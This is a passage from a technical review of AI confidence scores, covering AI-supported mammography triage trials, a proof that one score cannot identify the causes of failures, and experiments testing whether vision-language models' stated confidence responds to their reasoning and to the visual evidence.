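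The chest X-ray results show why this correction may not be enough. Oedema was present in 17% of the Stanford X-rays and 2% of the NIH ones, so a larger share of oedema flags should have been right at Stanford. But the classifier also scored the Stanford cases differently, and nearly all fell below the threshold. The developer would need labelled X-rays from Stanford to discover this.

### A randomised trial of triage

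The strongest evidence that score-based triage works in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two reading procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, while one read the rest. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44% among the first 80,000 women.

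The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI procedure met the standard for being no worse because the whole confidence interval is below the trial's limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI procedure detected a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

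The trial does not isolate the effect of triage, because radiologists in the AI group could see the risk scores and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. Those marks may account for some or all of the additional cancers found. The trial also used mammograms from only one manufacturer's machines, read by radiologists at a single centre.

The MASAI score measures risk, not confidence in an answer. A calibrated system might put one woman's risk of cancer at 2% and another's at 97%. It would answer "no cancer" with 98% confidence for the first and "cancer" with 97% confidence for the second. A rule that sent low-confidence answers to a second radiologist would send neither mammogram. A rule based on risk would send the second woman's, because missing a cancer would be much worse than an unnecessary reading.

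A score of 10 does not mean that cancer is likely. The AI system assigns each score to about a tenth of mammograms, and screening in the AI group found cancer in about 6 women per 1,000. Even if all of those women had scored 10, screening would have found cancer in only about 6% of the women with that score.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another randomised trial, which used a risk score to select women for a different test. Researchers invited women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned participants to have an MRI or not. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months of the original screening.

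Thresholds chosen in advance can also hold up on new patients. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, AI using one such threshold was non-inferior to ten experienced radiologists in both sensitivity and specificity. But the AI results did not influence patient care, so the study tested the threshold but not routing. Some clinics have to start without local evidence. According to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, Mozambique's national programme used a manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 until it could calibrate locally.

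A software update can also change the effect of a fixed threshold. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older version of a mammography system gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that sends every exam scored 10 to two radiologists should recheck its results after an update, even if the rule and the patients stay the same.

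### Why screening missed the cancers

Investigators could not learn from the risk score why screening had missed a cancer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which the AI system gave the top score to 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers. In such a case, a radiologist may have overlooked a visible tumour or judged it harmless, or the mammogram may have shown no sign of the cancer. A second reader might catch an overlooked tumour, but one that was invisible on the mammogram would require another kind of scan.

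*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. Radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms and found visible signs of cancer on 37, which they classified as potentially missed cancers, and none on the other 82. An AI system scored the same mammograms, but the classification came from the radiologists.

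An AI system can give a mammogram a high score, such as 10, because of a harmless spot in one breast while missing a visible tumour in the other, so the score alone does not show that the system found the tumour. In Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists reviewed the mammograms that preceded 429 interval cancers and checked whether the AI system had located the cancer correctly.

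## Can a single number say why an answer is wrong?

A high risk score does not show what in the mammogram produced it. Prakash and colleagues prove more generally that if failures of different types can have the same score, no rule based only on the score can identify the type of every failure correctly. The score could still indicate that some causes are more probable than others.

### The proof and an example

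Let $C$ be the score and $F$ the failure type of a wrong answer. A diagnosis rule assigns a failure type to each value of $C$.

1. Wrong answers with the same score all get the same type, because the rule reads nothing else.
2. If each value goes with one type, a table listing the type for each value makes no mistakes.
3. If two types share a value, the rule can name only one of them there, so it misdiagnoses every failure of the other type.

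An error-free rule therefore exists exactly when no two types share a value (ignoring values that have zero probability). When several types share a value $c$, the best rule names the most common one, and its error rate at that value is

$$1 - \max_f P(F = f \mid C = c)$$

Averaging this quantity over all the scores of wrong answers gives the lowest error rate that any rule based on the score alone can reach.

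Suppose a vision-language model gives 100 wrong answers a score of 0.9. Blur caused 40 of them, the model guessed without using the image in 35, and it reversed a relation in 25. The best rule based only on the score labels all 100 as "blur" and is wrong 60 times. Picking causes at random in the same proportions would average 65.5 mistakes.

Calibration fixes only the share of answers that are wrong at each score, so even a calibrated score doesn't explain why an answer is wrong. If a model is calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 answers it scores at 0.9 will be wrong, but blurry images could have caused all of those errors or none of them.

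Prakash and colleagues also count "no failure" as a label, for right answers. With that label included, the proposition requires the score to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly before diagnosis begins. For the 1,000 answers that score 0.9, the best rule would label every one "no failure" and be wrong about 100 of them. The version restricted to wrong answers is more informative, because it tests whether the score helps once someone knows that the answer is wrong.

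The proof does not depend on the score being a single number. A developer could encode the cause of a failure in the third decimal place, with 0.901 for blur, 0.902 for a guess and 0.903 for a reversed relation. Each value would then correspond to one type of failure, and the scores would barely change. But something else would first have to identify the cause. The obstacle is that failures with different causes get similar values from ordinary confidence scores, and the extent of this overlap has to be measured.

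### A signal that helps diagnosis but not abstention

A developer could rerun each question with a blank canvas in place of the image and record whether the answer stays the same. For the 1,000 answers that score 0.9, the results might be:

| With a blank canvas | Right | Wrong: blur | Wrong: guess | Wrong: reversed relation | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | 450 | 8 | 35 | 7 | 10% |
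| Answer changes | 450 | 32 | 0 | 18 | 10% |

The best diagnosis for a wrong answer is now "guess" if the answer stays the same and "blur" if it changes. This is correct for 67 of the 100 failures, up from 40. But 10% of the answers in each row are wrong, so the test result is no reason to withhold one group rather than the other.

Prakash and colleagues' role-separation theorem describes when this can happen. Let $Z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $S$ be the second signal, and let $T$ be the failure type among wrong answers. The theorem has three conditions:

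- Among wrong answers, $T$ depends on $S$. In the example, guesses are much more common when the answer stays the same.
- Among wrong answers, $T$ does not depend on $C$. The split of 40, 35 and 25 would have to be the same at every score.
- $P(Z = 1 \mid C, S) = P(Z = 1 \mid C)$. For answers with the same score, the second signal gives no further information about whether they are right.

The equation in the last condition means that the chance of being right is the same with or without $S$, so the best abstention rule can ignore $S$. The other two conditions mean that $S$ carries information about the failure type that the score lacks, so using both can give a better diagnosis than using the score alone.

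The theorem proves that diagnosis and abstention can require different information, but not that they do in any particular system. One signal could easily help with both. If answers that stay the same when a blank canvas replaces the image are often guesses, and guesses are often wrong, the blank-canvas test will help detect errors as well as diagnose them. This seems to happen on POPE, a set of questions about which objects appear in a picture. When Prakash and colleagues added their probe results to the confidence score, AUROC for separating errors from right answers rose from 0.823 to 0.860. The probes therefore appear to carry information about correctness that the score lacks.

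A developer can also make abstention worse by combining the signals badly. Suppose a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6, and the developer multiplies each score by a penalty factor based on the second signal. If the factors are 0.5 for the right answer and 0.9 for the wrong one, the new scores are 0.45 and 0.54, so the wrong answer now ranks higher. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the lower-scored answer's factor to the higher-scored answer's factor (here 1.8) exceeds the ratio of the higher original score to the lower one (1.5).

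Three formulas of this kind ranked answers worse overall than the plain score in Prakash and colleagues' tests. This is evidence against the formulas, but it doesn't prove the signals are useless for abstention, because a formula fitted to marked answers could give a signal less weight, or none, where it doesn't help.

### Partial information

Prakash and colleagues apply the same reasoning to abstention. A score can perfectly separate the answers a model should give from those it should withhold only if the two groups never share a score. Almost every real score fails this test. Claude Haiku's did in the grading experiment, yet its low scores still identified many of the hard cases. So the fact that a score cannot diagnose every failure perfectly is weak evidence that it cannot help with diagnosis at all.

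Suppose another 100 wrong answers score 0.5, and that blur makes a model less confident:

| Score | Blur | Guess | Reversed relation | Best diagnosis | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 35 | 25 | Blur | 60 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 10 | Blur | 20 |

The probability of blur is 80% at the lower score and 40% at the higher one. But blur is the best diagnosis at both scores, so using the score leads to 80 mistakes in 200 failures, the same number as labelling every failure "blur".

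Using the score reduces the number of mistakes only if it changes which cause is most probable. If the failures at 0.9 were instead 25 from blur, 35 from guesses and 40 from reversed relations, the best diagnosis at that score would be "reversed relation". Using the score would still lead to 80 mistakes, but ignoring it would now lead to 95.

Information that leaves the best diagnosis unchanged can still help us choose a repair. Suppose a new photograph costs $1, corrects every error due to blur and no others, and is worth $2 if it corrects the error. The photograph is then worth taking when the probability of blur is above 50%. In the table, that means taking new photographs for the failures that score 0.5 but not for those that score 0.9.

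Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2012), in *On the Potential Inadequacy of Mutual Information for Feature Selection*, give a medical example of the same effect. Patients belong to one of two classes, with shares of 31.6% and 68.4%, and a doctor can perform only one of two tests. The usual measure of how much a test result $X$ reveals about the class $Y$ is their mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

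$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before the test, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty after it. One test removes 0.236 of the doctor's initial uncertainty of about 0.900 bits, or roughly a quarter. The probability that a patient is in the larger class is 99.2% after a positive result and 51.1% after a negative one. The doctor's best guess is therefore the larger class after either result, so the error rate is 31.6% with or without the test.

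The other test removes only 0.089 bits but lowers the error rate to 25.5%, because one of its results makes the smaller class more probable. In about 20% of the pairs of random problems that Frénay and colleagues compared, the problem with more information also had the higher error rate. The same researchers showed in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information* (2013) that this reversal can also happen when the classes are the same size. There, a test that removed 0.217 bits had an error rate of 31.4%, and one that removed 0.167 bits had an error rate of 26.5%.

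The role-separation theorem has this limit too. Its conditions require the failure type to depend on the second signal, but dependence alone doesn't guarantee fewer misdiagnoses. In the blank-canvas example, the improvement came from the 35 guesses, which became the most common cause when the answer stayed the same.

### Do real scores favour one type of error?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, give a real example of partial information. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions and classified the errors by trying each question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but without adding facts. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least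 once, they called it expressed uncertainty.

These types are useful because they describe what could correct an error. On average, uncertainty-based methods corrected 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% of the confabulations.

Seven uncertainty-based detectors scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspect answers. When some of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the average score was 0.57 for expressed uncertainty and 0.42 for each of the other two types of error. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, since an error counts as expressed uncertainty only if the model expresses doubt. The averages also varied widely between detectors.

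The detectors' average detection rates suggest that a flag would do little for diagnosis. They flagged 69% of expressed uncertainty, 64% of semantic illusions and 50% of confabulations. Applying these rates to 1,000 wrong answers with the same mix of types that Kim and colleagues found gives:

| Error type | All wrong answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 640 | 410 | 230 |
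| Expressed uncertainty | 320 | 221 | 99 |
| Confabulation | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A flag raises the probability of expressed uncertainty only from 32% to 34%. Semantic illusion is the most common type among both flagged and unflagged answers, so the best diagnosis is the same either way. A single good detector might do better than these averages, and its full range of scores could be more informative than a flag.

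In Prakash and colleagues' data, a classifier given the confidence score and the model's name could also partly distinguish questions about attributes from questions about objects (AUROC 0.634), and unanswerable questions from answerable ones (AUROC 0.707). But these categories included questions the models had answered correctly, so the figures don't measure how well the score separates causes of error.

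### Would several scores escape the argument?

Each component could instead have its own score, for example for how clearly the model saw the image, whether it used the image and how well it compared the objects. If each failure lowered only the score of the component responsible, the three scores would identify the cause of all 100 failures in the original example.

The proof still applies, but to combinations of scores. Perfect diagnosis now requires each combination to correspond to only one failure type, which is easier because there are many more combinations than values of a single score. Three scores with ten possible values each have up to 1,000 combinations.

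The additional scores help only if they vary separately. If one is always 0.1 below another, the pair carries no more information than either score alone. Scores with different names can still vary together. Many methods divide an image classifier's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two parts were highly correlated in every method it tested that represents uncertainty as a distribution over predictions.

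The researchers then used corrupted images, which should mainly increase the epistemic part. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlations between the two parts generally fell only slightly. On the smaller CIFAR-10 set, the parts became more correlated in the method where they had been least correlated. The small remaining differences could still be useful, but a developer would have to test that on labelled failures.

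Kim and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Detectors that relied on doubt expressed in the text were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Detectors that used the model's internal states found confabulations more often than semantic illusions. A developer with both kinds of score might therefore learn something about the type of error from the difference between them. For example, an answer that sounds confident but is flagged by the internal-state detector would be more likely to be a confabulation. Kim and colleagues did not test the detectors in combination, so it is unclear how often the difference would change the best diagnosis.

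## Does stated confidence respond to bad reasoning or missing evidence?

If a confidence score explains why an answer is wrong, it should change when the cause of the error changes. Suppose a model locates a cone and a car correctly but then reverses the relation between them. If its stated confidence reflects the quality of its reasoning, it should be lower with that mistake than without it. If it reflects the visual evidence, it should fall when someone blurs the cone. Researchers have tested this by changing the answer, the reasoning or the image and measuring the stated confidence again.

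### Swapping the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, kept the question the same and changed the answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B up to 30 different answers to each trivia question, or the listed options for multiple-choice questions. For every pair of answers to the same question, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible confidence rating. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between them is

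$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The measure is zero when the two sets of ratings are identical and 0.693 when they have no rating in common. The values clustered near zero on all three question sets, so the models often gave much the same confidence whichever answer they received.

Two features of the test make this result look stronger than it is. Seo and colleagues counted two sets of probabilities as similar if their JSD was at most 0.1, which allows a noticeable change. For example, a model might state 0.9 confidence 90% of the time for one answer and 60% of the time for another, and state 0.5 otherwise. Its average confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.74, but the JSD is only 0.06. Many pairs also consist of two wrong answers, which should both get low confidence. Half of all pairs are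 like this when a question has four options and one right answer.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and Llama 3.1 on trivia questions and Mistral 7B on logic questions still mostly stated high confidence. The models were evidently not basing their confidence on the answer. But Kim and Kang found that stated confidence can depend on how a supplied answer is written.

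ADVICE is also a training method that makes confidence depend more on the answer. Seo and colleagues took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ are the model's average confidence in the right and wrong answers, the training minimises

$$\max(0,\ 0.6 - \text{JSD}) + \max(0,\ 1 - (\mu_r - \mu_w)) + |1 - (\mu_r + \mu_w)|$$

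along with a term that preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The first part pushes the two sets of confidence probabilities apart. By itself, it would be satisfied by a model that was more confident in the wrong answer, so the second part rewards higher confidence in the right one. The third part pushes the two averages towards a sum of 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1.

The training used only trivia questions, so the other two sets test whether the effect carries over.

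| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.501 → 0.659 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logic (LogiQA) | 0.391 → 0.119 | 0.509 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.562 → 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.692 |
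| Llama 3.1 8B | Logic (LogiQA) | 0.538 → 0.230 | 0.505 → 0.579 |

After training, replacing the answer with padding lowered the stated confidence substantially, which suggests that the models had begun to use the answer when stating their confidence. But their confidence still did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones on logic questions, where AUROC stayed below 0.6. The experiments covered only short answers and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the method would help a model judge a long chain of reasoning.

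### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained vision-language models to state two scores, a visual confidence and a reasoning confidence. The model describes the image, reasons about it, and then gives each part a score from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two scores after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

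Scores of 0.3 for vision and 0.9 for reasoning combine to give 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60, so one weak part lowers the combined score considerably.

As in RLCR, the training rewards right answers and applies a Brier penalty to the overall confidence. The visual score needs a target of its own, but the training data doesn't say whether each description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues substituted a measure of visual certainty:

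$$S = \ln D - \ln H$$

$D$ is how much the description's token probabilities change when random masking hides 80% of the image. $H$ is the average entropy of those probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure what to write. If $D$ is 2 and $H$ is 0.5, $S$ is 1.39. If $D$ is 0.2 and $H$ is 1, $S$ is −1.61. The method rescales $S$ to between 0 and 1 and penalises the squared difference between the rescaled value and the visual score. When an answer gets a poor reward, the training also penalises the least certain parts of the description more heavily.

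The target measures certainty, so it can be high when the model confidently misreads a picture. It separated accurate from inaccurate descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746 on 1,500 image descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had judged. This makes it a useful but imperfect substitute for labels.

The table shows how much each part of the method contributed for Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged over 13 test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
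|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR with one score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR with two scores | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores and the visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two scores didn't help until the visual score had its own target. With the full method, the two scores also varied separately. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. On 1,000 responses the researchers labelled by hand, visual confidence was much lower when the model had misread the image. This is evidence that the visual score can help locate some errors.

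However, Xiao and colleagues reviewed samples by hand to find out why confident answers were wrong. They sorted wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40 into three types. The most common was visual hallucination, in which the model reported something the image didn't show. The others were reasoning bias, in which it relied on faulty logic, and shortcut reliance, in which prior expectations overrode the image.

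The two scores could not have replaced this review. Neither measures shortcut reliance, and the harmonic mean can exceed 0.40 only if both scores exceed 0.25, so no error in this group has a very low visual score that would flag it. But annotators who sort errors by hand can easily disagree about the causes, as they did in the study behind the cone-and-car example.

### Replacing, hiding and interrupting the reasoning

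In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the text it wrote beforehand. This text, which they call the trajectory, consists of the image description, the reasoning and the answer. They mainly compared Qwen3-VL-4B with the same model after VL-Calibration.

The first experiment replaced one part of the trajectory at a time. The table shows how often two versions gave similar confidence probabilities, using the same JSD limit of 0.1 as ADVICE. The ranges cover four sets of visual mathematics questions.

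| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Confidence changed less often after calibration training, but this doesn't show that the model failed to respond to bad reasoning. Another model wrote the replacements, with instructions to describe the image accurately in a different way or to reach the same answer by a different method. Two accurate descriptions or two valid arguments should get similar confidence. The answer row is more worrying because the answers did differ, although some pairs again contained two wrong answers.

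In the second experiment, the model wrote its reasoning as usual, and the researchers then hid 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reasoning tokens, chosen at random, before it stated its confidence. The question, image and answer remained visible. Average confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%. When all the reasoning was hidden, confidence rose again, in some cases to a higher level than when all the reasoning was visible.

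The third experiment tested whether confidence changed after the model expressed doubt with phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". These phrases appeared in 22.5% of the base model's trajectories and 57.2% of the calibrated model's. Yang and colleagues cut the reasoning off just before each phrase and again at the end of its sentence, then measured confidence at both points while keeping the final answer the same. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and neither model became consistently less confident. In one example, the base model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

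Despite that example, hesitation shouldn't always lower confidence. A model that writes "wait, I misread the angle" may be about to correct a mistake, which would justify more confidence in the final answer. The calibrated model's confidence also changed by more than 0.02 in about half of the cases, so the text had some effect. A better test would check separately whether confidence rises after successful corrections and falls after unsuccessful ones.

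### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues turned these tests into a measure called the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), which has two forms. TGS-self is the average difference between a model's confidence with its own reasoning visible and its confidence with all of that reasoning hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \text{reasoning visible}) - \mu(C \mid \text{reasoning hidden})\bigr]$$

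$\mu(C)$ is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. For example, a 70% chance of stating 0.9 and a 30% chance of stating 0.6 give an average of 0.81. If hiding the reasoning lowers the average to 0.75, the difference is 0.06.

TGS-pair measures how much confidence drops when a good trajectory is changed to contain a single error. A larger model wrote the good trajectories after receiving the correct answers. A smaller model then changed one visual detail or inserted one reasoning error, and a fixed rule produced the wrong answers. TGS-pair is the mean of the average drops for the three parts of the trajectory.

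The table gives averages over ten sets of visual questions. The ECE and AUROC values come from Xiao and colleagues' evaluation.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

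Calibration training cut the 4B model's ECE by almost three quarters, while its TGS-self fell from 0.043 to −0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.013). The 8B model's interval was just below zero (−0.029 to −0.005), so on average this model was slightly more confident when it couldn't use its own reasoning.

This contrast is good evidence that ECE and TGS-self measure different things, but weaker evidence that the calibrated model's confidence doesn't depend on its reasoning, because TGS-self averages increases and decreases together. Suppose a model's reasoning raises its confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 on the questions it gets right and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 on an equal number that it gets wrong. Its TGS-self is zero, even though its confidence moved in the right direction every time. A model whose reasoning raises its confidence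 in every answer, right or wrong, has a positive TGS-self. Averaging the size of the changes, and reporting right and wrong answers separately, would distinguish these cases.

TGS-pair avoids part of this problem because it specifies which version should get more confidence. Its values are small. A score of 0.053 is a drop of about half a point on a ten-point scale. The edits were small too, changing a median of 1.6% of the words in the descriptions and 1.3% in the reasoning. When another vision-language model compared 400 pairs of each kind, it identified the version with the error in 72% to 76% of pairs.

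The reasoning errors also left the final answer correct, so a model that can check the answer against the image need not lower its confidence much. A small drop is compatible with good calibration, but the score would not alert a reader to the faulty step. When the answer is wrong, confidence should fall sharply, and it probably didn't fall far enough. The calibrated 4B model's drop for a wrong answer was at most 0.16 (three times 0.053), if none of the three parts had a negative average.

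VL-Calibration worsened the 4B model's ECE on two broader question sets outside the main ten, from 0.317 to 0.352 on one and from 0.200 to 0.223 on the other. The evidence on TGS also comes mostly from the Qwen family of models. Yang and colleagues found similarly low values for InternVL3.5-8B, but its language component is also a Qwen model.

### What hiding the reasoning can show

The fall and recovery in confidence could reflect how unfamiliar the input is, rather than how much useful reasoning remains. When 75% of the reasoning tokens are hidden at random, the model can use only disconnected fragments of reasoning, which it would not see in ordinary use. When all of them are hidden, it has a question, an image and an answer, which is closer to an ordinary prompt for a direct answer.

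Even complete masking gives the model an unusual input. The hidden tokens keep their positions, which leaves a long gap before the answer, and VL-Calibration had trained the model to state its confidence only after a description and reasoning. The experiment shows that the model can state high confidence without using its reasoning, but not that it does so when the reasoning is available. Researchers could compare the confidence stated under masking with the confidence a model states after a direct answer, or after fluent reasoning copied from another question.

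Other experiments suggest that stated confidence can respond to reasoning. *ReFIne* (2025) describes a model trained to assess its own reasoning before stating its confidence. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning just before this assessment, average confidence fell for both right and wrong answers, even when the final answer stayed the same. The corruption included incoherent text as well as errors, so the incoherence may explain part of the fall. Kumaran and colleagues found that a reasoning model's activations contained information related to its stated confidence throughout the reasoning, especially towards the end.

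Confidence can also change when the reasoning does not. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model stated lower confidence on average when its partial solution followed the plain problem than when the same solution appeared with additional context. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that token-probability confidence tends to rise when vision-language models reason before answering, and attributes the rise to the reasoning converging on a conclusion. Reasoning that ends with "so the cone is on the left" will make the answer "left" more probable even if the reasoning is faulty.

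Jeripity Venkata (2026) views stated confidence more favourably, arguing in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* that it reveals more about a model's decision than the written argument does. When models reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their arguments were almost as similar as when they reached the same one (0.784 against 0.817 on a similarity scale). This is a reason to distrust the arguments, but it doesn't by itself show that the confidence scores are a better guide.

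### Taking away the visual evidence

Xiao and colleagues gave models questions from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, with and without the pictures. Removing the pictures had a large effect on the models' stated confidence.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| After RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

VL-Calibration clearly made the model more responsive to missing evidence. This doesn't contradict the low TGS values, because the image stayed visible in those experiments. A model can base its confidence on the image and question without depending much on the description it wrote. But a missing image is easy to notice, and the result may not carry over to subtler problems such as poor light or a small blurred object.

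Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, removed less of the evidence. For a question such as whether there is a spoon in the picture, software located the spoon and blurred only that part. Zhang then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t p(t \mid \text{original image})\,\ln\frac{p(t \mid \text{original image})}{p(t \mid \text{blurred image})}$$

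Zhang called a model insensitive on a question if its Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) for that question was below 0.05. The share of questions on which a model was insensitive ranged from 40% to 97% across six models and three sets of questions about visual details.

The models did respond to the image as a whole. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of questions fell below 0.05, compared with about 42% when the blur covered only the relevant region. Insensitivity to that region can also be reasonable, because the rest of the picture may contain enough evidence or the object may still be recognisable through the blur. If the question is about an object that isn't there, blurring part of the picture shouldn't change the answer.

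Zhang also trained probes on the part of each model that processes images. On 83 pictures where Qwen3-VL had been insensitive, the probes distinguished blurred from original pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The models' most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same pictures. Zhang concludes that the information reached the image-processing part but didn't affect the answer. But noticing a blur is easier than noticing that an object has become unrecognisable, so the probes may have detected a change that was irrelevant to the question.

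The result most relevant to explaining failures is that stated confidence barely correlated with VSI on POPE, a set of questions about which objects appear in a picture. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.05 for all six models, so high stated confidence is almost no indication of whether the answer depended on the relevant part of the picture. High token-probability confidence doesn't guarantee that it did, either. In six examples that Zhang presents, three models gave the same wrong answers with a confidence above 0.99, even though blurring the evidence had almost no effect on their output.

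VSI itself does not reliably predict errors. For Qwen3-VL on POPE, 10.5% of answers were wrong in the least sensitive fifth and none in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, another set of questions about visual details, the pattern reversed, with 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. Using the relevant part of a picture is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

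### Judging the question or judging the reasoning

Like the probe that only detects obscure dates, a stated confidence could predict correctness from the difficulty of the question alone. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asks models to read a set of questions and estimate how many they could answer correctly, without answering any. Whatever such an estimate is based on, it can't be the quality of an answer. Scores of this kind can perform well on the usual measures, as a made-up example with 200 questions shows:

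| Questions | Right | Wrong | Score given to every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 hard | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |

A confidence score can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and an AUROC of 0.81, higher than VL-Calibration's average of 0.763, and still be the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question. ADVICE tests for this weakness by changing the answer, and the untrained models did poorly.

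A model can also judge an answer correctly without using the reasoning that precedes it. Suppose it looks at the cone and the car again, works out that the cone is on the right, and gives low confidence to the answer "left". It has checked the answer and not just estimated how hard the question is, but its confidence would be the same whatever argument had led to "left". Another model might use the reasoning, but only as a sign of difficulty. It would become less confident after a long argument with many corrections, without checking whether any step is valid.

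Yang and colleagues suggest that calibrated models have learned how often they are right at each level of difficulty. This is plausible, but their experiments don't compare stated confidence with a measure of difficulty, and a positive TGS-pair implies that the models use some of what they have written. Researchers could test for dependence on difficulty by comparing stated confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. To test whether a model judges its reasoning, they would have to keep the answer the same and compare stated confidence after sound and flawed reasoning.

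The distinction matters to a developer repairing a faulty step, because a score based on difficulty would stay the same after the step was corrected.

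## What produces the score, and can the score itself be explained?

Experiments that change an answer, its reasoning or an image show what affects a model's stated confidence, but not how the model produces it. Researchers have traced part of that process by reading and altering the activations of open models. Others have developed methods that identify which parts of an input made a model uncertain. This work can explain a score, but it explains a model's error only if the same factor affected the score and caused the error.

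### When the model forms its confidence

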